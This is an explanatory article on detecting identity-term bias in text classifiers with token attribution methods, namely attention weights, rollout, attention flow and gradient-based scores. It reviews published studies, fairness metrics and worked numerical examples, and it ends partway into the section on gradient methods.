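# Attention-based and gradient-based explanations for detecting bias in text classifiers

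## What does it mean for an explanation to reveal bias?

A text classifier assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as toxic and non-toxic. Here, a classifier is biased if its output depends on words that name a race, gender or religion when it should not. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions or billions of internal numbers, and nobody can find such a dependence by looking through them. Researchers therefore use input-based explanations, which give every word of a text a score for its part in the output. Some methods take the scores from attention weights inside the network, some from gradients (how fast the output changes as the input changes), and some from perturbation, which means removing or masking a word and running the classifier again. An auditor who finds a high score on "Muslim" in a harmless comment has some reason to suspect bias. The strength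 of that reason depends on what the score measures and what the auditor means by bias.

### Classifiers and sensitive tokens

A classifier first splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It then replaces each token with an embedding, a long list of numbers that the network can process. The network outputs a probability for each class, and a site that uses the classifier picks a threshold, say 0.5, above which it counts a comment as toxic.

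The research uses two main model designs. Encoder-only models such as BERT process the whole text in both directions, and developers fine-tune them on human-labelled comments. Decoder-only models such as Qwen3 process text from left to right and generate an answer, so the user gives them the comment in a prompt and asks for a yes or no on whether it is toxic. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra et al., 2025) tests both designs, with much of its data coming from Civil Comments. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon et al., 2019) describes this collection, which includes 450,000 comments labelled for the identities they mention.

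A sensitive token, such as "woman", "Muslim" or "she", names or marks a social group. Wang and colleagues left out comments with slurs, reasoning that a slur can be fair evidence of toxicity. The interesting cases are those where the classifier reacts to a neutral group word.

Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw documented such a reaction early on in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017). They trained convolutional networks, an older design, on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score because "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic training comments but only 0.5% of training comments overall, leaving the networks too few harmless examples to learn the difference. To measure the effect, the researchers put 51 identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic ("I hate all ...")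 and half not ("I am a ... person, ask me anything"). They then added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected terms to the training data, which reduced the variation in false positive rates between terms by more than a quarter. Adding the same number of random passages did not reduce it at all, which is decent evidence that the imbalance was a cause.

### Two measures of bias

One way to define bias is to compare error rates. A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier marks as toxic, and a false negative is a toxic comment that it lets through. Let $m_g$ be the accuracy, false positive rate or false negative rate on comments about group $g$, and let $\bar{m}$ be the average of that rate over all groups $G$. Wang and colleagues define group disparity as

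$$\mathrm{Disp}_m = \sum_{g \in G} |m_g - \bar{m}|$$

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.10 for comments about Christians, 0.12 for comments about Jews and 0.20 for comments about Muslims. The average is 0.14, and the disparity is the sum of each group's distance from that average, 0.04 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.12. With two groups, the disparity equals the gap between their rates. For the BERT model that Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on race-related comments, the false negative rates for comments about Black people and comments about white people differed by about 10 percentage points.

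Group disparity is measured over a whole set of labelled comments, but an explanation concerns one prediction, so we need a way to measure bias in a single prediction. The usual one is the swap test, which changes the identity term in a sentence and compares the scores. In *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) ran this test on a toxicity classifier similar to Dixon's. "Some people are gay" scored 0.98 and "Some people are straight" scored 0.02. The same sentence scored 0.46 with "Muslim", 0.28 with "Jewish" and 0.04 with "Christian".

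Wang and colleagues turn the swap into a number for each text, its individual unfairness. Write $x$ for the original text, $g$ for the group it names, $x^{(g')}$ for the same text with group $g'$ put in, and $f_{\hat{y}}$ for the probability of the class that the classifier predicted for the original. Then

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \left| f_{\hat{y}}(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1} \sum_{g' \neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\big(x^{(g')}\big) \right|$$

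A comment might score 0.72 for toxicity when it says "Muslim", 0.41 when it says "Christian" and 0.45 when it says "Jewish". The two swapped versions average 0.43, so the individual unfairness is |0.72 − 0.43| = 0.29. A site with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the "Muslim" version but not the other two.

The formula averages the scores of the swapped versions before it takes the difference, so swaps that move the score in opposite directions cancel. A comment at 0.60 whose swapped versions score 0.40 and 0.80 has an individual unfairness of zero. Garg and colleagues take the absolute differences first and then average them, which gives 0.20 for that comment and the same 0.29 for the earlier one. The order makes no difference for race and gender, where Wang and colleagues compare two groups, but for religion, where they compare three, their measure can understate how much the group word affects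 the score.

A classifier can do well on group disparity and badly on individual unfairness, or the reverse. Garg and colleagues explain that if two groups appear in different kinds of comment, a model can classify every real comment correctly and still misclassify the swapped versions, which never occur in the data. Wang and colleagues saw the opposite pattern when they added swapped copies of the training comments to BERT's training set. Average individual unfairness on race fell from 3.17 to 0.50 percentage points, but the gap in false positive rates rose from 0.50 to 5.88 points, and the gap in false negative rates rose from about 10 to about 18. A claim that an explanation reveals bias is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which kind. Token scores are closer to individual unfairness, since both concern the effect of one word in one text.

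### What a token score is

An attribution score $a_i^c$ is the number that an explanation method gives token $i$ for its part in one prediction, with respect to class $c$. In many methods, a positive score means that the token pushed the output towards the class and a negative score means that it pushed the output away, but some methods produce only magnitudes.

Sensitive token reliance is the score of the sensitive token. If a text has several, at positions $S$, Wang and colleagues take the one with the largest absolute value and keep its sign:

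$$\mathrm{reliance}(x, c) = a_{j^*}^c, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_{j \in S} |a_j^c|$$

If "she" has a score of 0.10 and "woman" a score of −0.25, the reliance is −0.25. They also tried the sum and the average and got similar results, so this choice seems to matter little.

It matters more whether the scores reflect what happens inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but is wrong about the model. Such a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge has no sign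 that it is wrong.

People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, because if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with the explanation does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the content-word highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the classifier worked. An auditor who already suspects a classifier of prejudice against Muslims will likewise find a high score on "Muslim" convincing whether or not the score is faithful.

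Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input, because any explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong for some input. Token scores simplify the model by treating each part of the text as a separate contribution. In "I hate all Muslims", the toxicity comes from the verb and the group word together, so any division of the credit between them is partly a convention of the method.

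### From a high score to unfair treatment

Auditors usually make two inferences, either of which can be wrong. For example, they infer from a high score for the word "Muslim" that the classifier used the word, and then infer from this that the classifier treats comments about Muslims unfairly.

A high score for a feature doesn't establish that the model uses it if the score is unfaithful. A low score can also be manipulated to hide the model's use of a feature. Balkır, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Applying Explainability Methods to Improve the Fairness of NLP Models*, list work on "fairwashing", in which a developer manipulates a model's explanations so that protected attributes look unimportant while the model goes on using them.

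The step from use to unfair treatment is weaker than it looks even when the score is perfectly faithful. Garg and colleagues trained one version of their classifier with a single placeholder in place of every identity word on their training list. That version necessarily gives "Some people are gay", "straight", "Jewish" and "Muslim" the same score, and the score was 0.61. Individual unfairness among those four words is zero. Yet "Some people are Christian" scored only 0.16, because "Christian" was not on the list and stayed in the text as an ordinary word. The placeholder itself apparently adds a good deal of toxicity, and a faithful explanation would probably give it a high score. An auditor who concluded from that score that the classifier treats gay and straight people differently would be mistaken. (The auditor could still object that mentioning any listed group makes a comment look worse,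 which is a different complaint.)

Sometimes the classifier is right to use the group word. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so giving them equal scores would be an error. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example of a post telling Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" leaves the label unchanged, but with "women" the sentence is no longer hate speech of that kind. There is some evidence that such cases matter in practice. When Garg and colleagues trained a classifier to give nearly equal outputs across swaps, it missed 83 toxic comments with identity terms that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers reviewed all 83 and judged that a swap would change the correct label in 27.

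Even when a difference in scores is real and unjustified, who it harms depends on how the scores are used. Dixon and colleagues reserve "unintended bias" for the model and "unfairness" for the effect of its use. If a site deletes comments above a threshold, a classifier that scores comments too high for containing "gay" silences people who write about being gay. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish each one as they clear it, the same comments may appear sooner than others. If they publish in batches, there may be no effect on anyone.

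Two ideas of fairness underlie the auditor's reasoning, which Balkır and colleagues call outcome fairness and procedural fairness. Group disparity and individual unfairness both concern outcomes. Procedural fairness concerns how a decision is made. For example, it would require a program that sorts job applications to rely on skills and ignore names and pronouns, whatever the resulting acceptance rates. A token score is at most evidence about procedure. Someone who thinks a classifier should never use a group word needs only a faithful score showing that it did, but someone who cares about outcomes also needs an argument that connects the score to what happens to people. Much of the disagreement over these methods is about whether that connection holds.

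### Why not simply swap the word?

The swap test measures individual unfairness directly, so the case for using scores depends on how hard good swaps are to make.

Swapping group words requires a list of them, and a list made for one language does not work well in another. Bauer, Kaushal and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection*, had to compile 85 Dutch terms by hand. A translated English list would not have worked, because "Moroccan" matters a great deal in Dutch hate speech and "Sikh" hardly at all. Dutch also needs separate nouns and adjectives for many groups, with endings that change with the grammar. To keep the list manageable, they left out plural nouns and most adjective endings.

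Swapping a group term must also produce a sentence that somebody might write. "Christians go to church" becomes odd if only the first word changes. Garg and colleagues limited their test to comments of at most ten tokens, since swaps in short texts more often make sense. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues started from 77 group terms and kept a swap only if the language model GPT-2 rated the new sentence at least as likely as the original. When human annotators chose the better of two swaps, they agreed with this filter 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bauer and colleagues found that in Dutch the same filter let through ungrammatical sentences and accepted "young" as a replacement for "female" in a sentence about coming out as female. Substitution by fixed categories produced better grammar but turned "speak Dutch" into "speak Latina".

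Attention and gradient scores avoid this second problem because the classifier runs on the original comment. They only partly avoid the first, because a person reading one explanation can notice a suspicious word without a list, but an automatic audit still needs a list of sensitive tokens. A short list may be enough. Wang and colleagues computed reliance from just five pronouns ("he", "his", "him", "she", "her") and measured unfairness with their full vocabulary of 222 words per gender. The fairness correlation, the correlation across predictions between reliance and individual unfairness, barely changed. This result is encouraging for gender, but pronouns are probably the easiest case, and race and religion have no equally small set of words that appears so often.

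Explanation scores can save people the work of writing and vetting swapped texts, but they do not generally save computing time. Wang and colleagues note that explanations often take more computing time to produce than a swap-based fairness check on the same kind of data. Researchers also still need swaps to test whether the scores track unfair treatment, and an incomplete word list or an unnatural sentence can distort that test.

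## How do attention weights, rollout and flow score a word?

Attention weights are the easiest token scores to obtain, because most current classifiers already compute them to make a prediction. BERT and Qwen3 are transformers, networks whose layers update each token's vector with information from other tokens' vectors. An attention weight is one token's share in another token's update, so a high weight on "Muslim" suggests that the classifier used that word. But BERT produces over a hundred thousand weights for a 30-token comment, and an auditor needs one number per token. Last-layer attention, rollout and flow each reduce the weights to one number per token, and they can rank the same two words in opposite orders.

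### From attention weights to a token score

Let $X$ be a matrix with one row per token, holding that token's current vector. Each layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head multiplies $X$ by three matrices of learned numbers and so gives every token a query, a key and a value:

$$Q = XW^Q, \qquad K = XW^K, \qquad V = XW^V$$

It then compares every query with every key:

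$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key vector. The entry $A_{ij}$ is large when the query of token $i$ has a large dot product with the key of token $j$, compared with the other keys. The softmax function turns each row into positive numbers that sum to 1, so row $i$ holds the weights of all the tokens, including token $i$ itself, in the head's output for token $i$. The head outputs $AV$, which contains a weighted average of the value vectors for each token. The layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the product to $X$.

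The standard BERT model has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each head produces one attention matrix. For a 30-token input, each of the 144 matrices has 900 weights, which makes 129,600 in total. Reducing these to one score per token requires three choices.

One choice is which row of attention weights to read. BERT places a classification token, CLS, in front of the text, and the final decision depends only on that token's vector after the last layer. The CLS row is therefore the only row in the last layer that affects the output. A decoder-only model has no CLS token and bases its answer on the vector of the last token in the prompt, so the auditor reads that token's row instead.

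The auditor also has to choose a layer, usually the last, and to combine the heads, usually by averaging them. With $\bar{A}^{(L)}$ for the averaged matrix of the last layer $L$, the score of token $i$ is

$$s_i = \bar{A}^{(L)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,i}$$

Because all these scores are positive, sensitive token reliance is the largest weight on any sensitive token. The weights in a row sum to 1, so they average 0.1 in a comment of 10 tokens and 0.02 in a comment of 50. The same identity word therefore tends to score lower in a longer comment, whatever its effect on the output. This may not matter much in practice, since Wang and colleagues tried normalising the scores from their explanation methods and got the best results with the raw scores.

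### Rollout

A more basic problem with last-layer weights is that they refer to positions, not words. By the last layer, the vector at the position of "smart" has taken in information from every other token, so a high weight there may partly reflect "woman". *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the original words.

Both start with a correction. A layer adds the output of attention to the vectors it received, and this addition, the residual connection, carries each token's own information forward whatever the attention weights are. If $A$ is the averaged attention matrix and we ignore the value transformation, the new vectors are $X + AX = (A + I)X$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. Rescaling so that each row sums to 1 again gives

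$$\tilde{A} = 0.5\,A + 0.5\,I$$

Rollout treats each entry of $\tilde{A}$ as the proportion of information that passes from one position to another. To find how much of an input word reaches CLS along one path through the layers, it multiplies the proportions along that path, and then it adds up all the paths. Matrix multiplication does exactly this:

$$R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-1)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(1)}, \qquad s_i = R_{\mathrm{CLS},\,i}$$

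The later layer stands on the left because the rows stand for the receiving token. The order is easy to get wrong. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection*, print the product with the first layer on the left, which under this convention would start from the CLS row of the first layer and trace the paths backwards. (Their code may of course do it correctly.)

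Suppose a model with two layers reads CLS, "woman" and "smart". After the residual correction, the first layer is

$$\tilde{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.3 & 0.1 \\ 0.05 & 0.9 & 0.05 \\ 0.1 & 0.25 & 0.65 \end{pmatrix}$$

with rows and columns in the order CLS, "woman", "smart". The CLS row of the second layer is (0.7, 0.05, 0.25). Undoing the correction gives the raw last-layer weights, 0.4 for CLS, 0.1 for "woman" and 0.5 for "smart". An auditor who stops there would conclude that "smart" matters five times as much as "woman".

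Rollout multiplies the second-layer row by the first-layer matrix:

$$s_{\text{woman}} = 0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.25 = 0.3175$$

$$s_{\text{smart}} = 0.7 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.05 + 0.25 \times 0.65 = 0.235$$

Now "woman" scores higher. Of its score, 0.21, or about two thirds, comes from information that CLS picked up in the first layer and carried forward. Another 0.0625 comes through the position of "smart", which contained some information from "woman" by the last layer. Last-layer attention leaves out the first contribution and wrongly assigns the second to "smart".

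The reversal depends on the residual correction, though. If attention contributed only a fifth of the first layer's output instead of half, and the second layer stayed the same, rollout would give 0.157 to "woman" and 0.244 to "smart", restoring the original order. The factor of 0.5 assumes that the two parts of the sum are equally large, which training does not guarantee.

### Flow

Attention flow uses the same corrected weights but treats them as capacities, like the widths of pipes. A word's score is the most that could flow between CLS in the last layer and that word if no connection carried more than its capacity and nothing leaked at the positions in between. This is a maximum flow problem, for which standard algorithms exist. The narrowest connection limits the flow along a single path, whereas rollout multiplies all the weights on the path. In a deeper network, paths can share a connection,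 so the algorithm cannot just add up their limits.

With two layers the paths to a given word share nothing, and the sum is easy:

$$s_{\text{woman}} = \min(0.7, 0.3) + \min(0.05, 0.9) + \min(0.25, 0.25) = 0.60$$

$$s_{\text{smart}} = \min(0.7, 0.1) + \min(0.05, 0.05) + \min(0.25, 0.65) = 0.40$$

| Method | "woman" | "smart" |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer attention | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Rollout | 0.3175 | 0.235 |
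| Flow | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Flow ranks the words in the same order as rollout here. The two can differ because rollout estimates how much information passes, and flow gives an upper limit on how much could pass. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout concentrates on fewer tokens, while flow spreads its scores over a set of important tokens without distinguishing sharply among them. This makes flow less useful to an auditor who wants to know whether "woman" mattered more than "smart".

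Flow also takes much more computation. For $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, Abnar and Zuidema give a complexity of $O(d \cdot n^2)$ for rollout and $O(d^2 \cdot n^4)$ for flow, so doubling the length of a comment multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer to compute the flows for one short sentence in GPT-2, an early decoder-only model. They suggest merging layers or grouping tokens when the computation takes too long. Wang and colleagues give a single timing for all attention methods, 0.027 seconds per comment on BERT and 0.112 on Qwen3-4B, because they consider methods in the same family to take about the same time. That is plausible for rollout but very unlikely for flow on long comments.

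### The original tests

Abnar and Zuidema tested the scores on a small model that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", the model should predict "singular" based on "key", not "cabinets". The task suits this test because grammar determines which word should matter. The model had 6 layers with 8 heads each, processed text in both directions and was right 96% of the time.

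They compared the attention scores with the results of a blank-out test, a form of occlusion that replaces each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and records how much the probability of the correct answer changes. Across 2,000 sentences, the rank correlation between these changes and the last layer's scores averaged 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. When they compared the scores with input gradients instead, the averages were 0.46, 0.54 and 0.61.

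Raw attention did badly only after the first layer. First-layer weights had a correlation of 0.69 with the blank-out test, about as good as rollout through all six layers. The correlation fell to 0.10 in the second layer and slightly below zero in the third and fourth. This supports the reasoning behind rollout and flow, because first-layer weights refer to single words, while later weights refer to vectors that already mix information from several words.

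The advantage of rollout and flow over raw attention nearly vanished on a more realistic classifier. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. By the same measure, flow had reached 0.61 on the verb model. Even the small advantage that remained is uncertain, because the test covered only 100 sentences and the correlations varied by about 0.2 between sentences. Gradients are not a ground truth either, so the low correlations could be partly due to errors in the gradients. Still, a toxicity filter is much more like a sentiment classifier than a model of verb agreement, so the high correlations on the verb model are probably a poor guide to how well rollout and flow would work in an audit.

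Abnar and Zuidema also looked at how BERT fills in a missing pronoun, a task closer to social bias. In "The author talked to Sara about ___ book", they compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" with the attention scores on "author" and "Sara". Rollout and flow matched the model's preference, but raw attention in the last layer did not. In "Mary convinced John of ___ love", only flow matched it. Two sentences are too few to choose a method by, but they show that rollout and flow can give different results on a question of gender.

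### What the weights leave out

None of the three scores depends on the class being explained. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) points out that rollout gives the same result for every class. In the example, "woman" scores 0.3175 for both "toxic" and "non-toxic". The scores also have no sign, so a word that raises the probability of "toxic" and a word that lowers it can both score high. Rollout adds contributions to the same word even when they should cancel. The lack of a sign matters less for finding individual unfairness, which is itself an absolute value, than for finding out which group the classifier disfavours.

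The weights also ignore the size of what they multiply. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrite the output of a head for token $i$ as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $f(x_j)$ is the vector of token $j$ after the value and output transformations. A token with a weight of 0.5 and a vector of length 1 adds less than a token with a weight of 0.1 and a vector of length 6. They therefore propose to score tokens by $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, the length of the weighted vector, and call this norm-based analysis.

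They applied it to BERT on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The classification token, the separator token that marks the end of a passage, and punctuation had very large attention weights, as earlier studies had found, but their vectors were so short that they contributed little. For the separator, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69. BERT's attention heads apparently put weight on the separator when the other tokens contain nothing relevant to them.

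For ordinary words, the correlation between weight and vector length was close to zero (−0.06), so weights don't mislead systematically in the same way. But the lengths still vary. The standard deviation within a head averaged 22% of the mean, and in the head with the widest spread the longest vector was 13 times the shortest. A fivefold difference in weight between two ordinary words will usually remain after correcting for vector length, but a 20% difference may not.

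Kobayashi and colleagues also found that rarer words have longer vectors. The rank correlation was 0.75 between rarity and vector length, and almost zero between rarity and attention weight. If this carries over to fine-tuned toxicity classifiers, attention weights would understate the influence of an uncommon identity word such as "Sikh" compared with a common one such as "woman". Nobody seems to have checked this for identity words.

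Averaging over heads loses information too. Metzger and colleagues give an example using a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of tweets. The model gave "John is a killer." a 0.95 probability of being negative, and "John is a good killer." 0.89. When they added a smiling emoji to the second sentence, the probability fell to 0.10 and the model classified the sentence as positive. Yet in all three sentences "killer" had the highest attention flow of any ordinary token, and the emoji's flow was low. When flow was calculated for single heads, the emoji had the maximum score of 1.0 in some of them.

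Like the emoji, an identity word could reverse the decision and still have a low average score, so an auditor who takes a low score to mean no bias could miss it. Looking at each head separately helps, but it again gives the auditor 144 scores instead of one.

Single heads are also hard to interpret. Metzger and colleagues examined a translation system that turned "The pilot lost her suitcase" into a German sentence with a male pilot. In one head the flow went mainly to "pilot lost her", and in another mainly to "pilot" and "suitcase". They inferred that the second head had little influence on the gender error and that the first was the one to investigate. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but it rests on attention alone. Switching off each head would be the obvious test.

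Finally, these methods leave out every part of the network that isn't attention. After the attention step, each layer passes every vector through a feed-forward network, which can amplify, change or discard the information attention has gathered. A final classification step then turns the CLS vector into a probability. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) states that attention-based methods, including rollout, show how information is routed inside the model and do not measure a token's influence on the prediction. A lot of information about "woman" can reach CLS and still have no effect on the output, because later steps don't use it.

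### Why early tokens gain weight in decoder-only models

Abnar and Zuidema tested only models that process text in both directions, and warned that rollout and flow would favour the first tokens in a decoder. Decoder-only models have a causal mask, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. Every position can therefore use the first token, while only the last position can use the last token. Each further layer adds to the early tokens' advantage, because they also reach the end of the text through the positions in between.

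Rollout can strongly favor the first token even when the content of the words makes no difference. Suppose each of three tokens attends equally to itself and every token before it. After the usual residual correction, the last token's attention row is (0.17, 0.17, 0.67). Rollout through two such layers gives (0.32, 0.24, 0.44), and through twelve layers, the first token gets 94% of the score.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) proves a general version of this result and finds that schemes for encoding word order, which often favour nearby tokens, only partly offset the effect. Metzger and colleagues tried to remove it by dividing each flow by a factor for its position, chosen so that a network with equal weights everywhere would give every token the same score. They found that the first token still contributed most in GPT-2 and in the dialogue model DialogPT, whatever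 the text was.

For DialoGPT, they suggest that the training data may be responsible, because Reddit conversations often consist of very short sentences or single words. The architecture seems a more likely cause. Trained models often develop "attention sinks", which are positions at or near the start of the input that receive a lot of weight regardless of meaning. A correction based on equal weights cannot remove them.

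*A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* (Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early tokens have as much influence as rollout assigns them. For ten decoder-only models, including Qwen3-8B, it used gradients to measure each position's influence, averaged over many texts. The measured influence was typically high at both ends of the text and low in the middle, whereas rollout assigned far too much to the start.

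The mismatch between two profiles is the average distance that score would have to move along the text to turn one into the other, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, this distance was 0.60 for rollout with the usual factor of 0.5. For Qwen3-8B, it was 0.57.

The factor of 0.5 was largely to blame. Herasimchyk and colleagues replaced it with a share $\lambda_t$ that they measured separately for each layer $t$, from the sizes of the vectors before and after the attention step:

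$$\tilde{A}^{(t)} = (1-\lambda_t)\,I + \lambda_t A^{(t)}, \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\|X^{(t)}\| + \|\mathrm{Attn}(X^{(t-1)})\| - \|X^{(t-1)}\|}{2\,\|X^{(t)}\|}$$

The distance fell to 0.09, both on average and for Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that standard rollout misplaces influence in decoder-only models. It doesn't show that the improved version ranks the words of a single comment correctly, because the comparison averages over texts, which removes the differences between words that an auditor cares about.

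Wang and colleagues' prompt begins with a description of the task, so every comment starts at the same position, after the instructions. Rollout will probably assign most of the score to the instructions and divide a small remainder among the words of the comment, somewhat favouring the early ones. "Muslims live next door to me" could then give "Muslims" a higher score than "My neighbours are Muslims" only because of word order. An auditor can compare scores for identity words at similar positions, or normalise by how many positions can attend to each token, which is roughly what Abnar and Zuidema recommended.

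### Is attention flow a Shapley value?

One argument for flow comes from game theory. Suppose a group of players earns a payoff together, and $v(S)$ is what a subset $S$ of them would earn alone. The Shapley value of a player is the average amount that the player adds on joining, over all orders in which the $n$ players could join:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi) \right]$$

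where $P_i^\pi$ is the set of players who come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. It is the only division of the payoff that gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, gives equal shares to players who always add the same, and remains consistent when two games are added together. In an explanation, the tokens are the players and some property of the prediction is the payoff. These guarantees are attractive for an audit. If a classifier never used "Muslim", its score would have to be zero.

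Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argue that attention flow has this property and that raw attention and rollout cannot have it, except in trivial cases. They reason that in raw attention each token gives out weights that sum to 1, so every token adds the same amount to the total, yet tokens receive different amounts. Their argument for flow requires that the players all come from the same layer, such as the input words, and that the payoff be the total flow through the network.

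Their proof assumes that blocking one input word leaves the flow through the others unchanged. Metzger and colleagues object that words in the same layer can compete for capacity further along. Suppose two words can each send 0.5 to a position that can pass on only 0.5 in total. Whichever word is added first contributes 0.5 and the other contributes nothing, so averaging over both orders gives each a Shapley value of 0.25. But a maximum flow algorithm may send the full 0.5 through one word, which violates the Shapley requirement that words with equal contributions get equal scores.

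The example with "woman" and "smart" has the same problem. If all three tokens send flow at once, the total is 1, because that is the combined capacity into CLS. But "woman" can carry between 0 and 0.60 of it, and "smart" between 0 and 0.40, without changing the total. The separate flows of 0.60 and 0.40 are the upper ends of these ranges. Recomputing the maximum flow for every subset of tokens and applying the formula gives Shapley values of 0.29 for "woman", 0.19 for "smart" and 0.52 for CLS.

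In *Generalized Attention Flow*, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) confirm that such ties are common in practice. They add a term to the problem that makes the solution unique and prove that the resulting scores are Shapley values. Metzger and colleagues obtain Shapley values more simply, by computing a separate flow for each token and defining a group's payoff as the sum of its members' flows, though they admit that this makes the result trivial.

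Even a repaired proof would not show an auditor how much a word affects the probability of "toxic", because the payoff in all these versions is an amount of attention flow. A score of zero would guarantee only that a word adds nothing to the flow, and a high score only that it adds a lot. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge part of this limit when they say that total flow reflects the model's confidence and not whether its prediction is correct. The emoji that reversed RoBERTa's decision despite a low average flow suggests that the link between flow and output can be weak.

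### Multiplying attention by its gradient

Several methods bring the output back in by weighting attention with its gradient, which measures how fast the score for a class would change if an attention weight changed. Chen and colleagues use a simple version in the last layer:

$$s_i = A^{(L)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,i} \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(L)}_{\mathrm{CLS},\,i}}$$

where $y$ is the model's score for the predicted class before its conversion to a probability. Suppose the raw weights are 0.5 for "smart" and 0.1 for "woman", and the gradients are 0.02 and 0.4. The products are 0.01 and 0.04, so "woman" matters more in spite of its small weight. With a gradient of −0.4, its score would be −0.04, which means that attention to "woman" pushed the output away from the class.

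This gives the score a sign and a target class, and the gradient reflects everything after the last attention step, including the feed-forward network. Mixing is still a problem because the weights still refer to positions in the last layer.

Chefer and colleagues address both problems. They start from the chosen class and pass a quantity called relevance back through the network, layer by layer, so that the total stays the same. In each layer $b$ they multiply the relevance $R^{(b)}$ of the attention weights by the gradient $\nabla A^{(b)}$, keep only the positive products, average over heads and add the identity matrix:

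$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I + \mathbb{E}_h\!\left(\nabla A^{(b)} \odot R^{(b)}\right)^{+}$$

The method then multiplies these matrices through the layers, as rollout does. It drops negative products, so a word that counts against "toxic" tends to get a score near zero. To find that word, an auditor has to run the explanation again for "non-toxic".

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht similarly compute flow in encoder-only models, using the positive part of attention times gradient as the capacities. *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient* (2026) instead uses the absolute value of the gradient, to remove the influence of the final classifier and isolate the behaviour of attention. This seems worse for a bias audit, since the final classifier turns the information about a group into a decision.

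Chen and colleagues compared attention times gradient with last-layer attention and rollout on news sentences in which experts had marked the words that make the reporting biased. By bias they mean political or editorial slant, not unequal treatment of groups. They measured how often each method ranks a marked word above an unmarked one, where 0.5 is chance. On BERT and RoBERTa models with ordinary fine-tuning, in two sizes each, last-layer attention scored between 0.47 and 0.55, rollout between 0.43 and 0.52, and attention times gradient between 0.58 and 0.69.

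The hybrid agreed best with the experts in all four models, and rollout did no better than chance, although results varied a great deal from sentence to sentence. Agreement with experts measures plausibility, so the hybrid may simply be better at picking words that people find suspicious. Rollout's failure is harder to interpret, because either rollout misrepresents these classifiers or the classifiers detect slant from words that the experts did not mark.

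## How do gradient and perturbation methods score the same word?

Unlike raw attention scores, gradient and perturbation scores are both based on the probability of a chosen class, but they can differ widely for the same word. In a simple classifier where "woman" raises the probability of "toxic" from 0.12 to 0.98, a common gradient method gives the word a score of 0.11 and occlusion gives it 0.86. An auditor could not tell from either score that replacing "woman" with "man" would lower the probability by only 0.01.

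### Gradients and saturation

Let $x_i$ be the embedding of token $i$, a list of $d$ numbers (768 in the standard BERT), and let $f_c$ be the classifier's probability for class $c$. The gradient for the token is

$$g_i = \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_i} = \left(\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{i1}}, \ldots, \frac{\partial f_c}{\partial x_{id}}\right)$$

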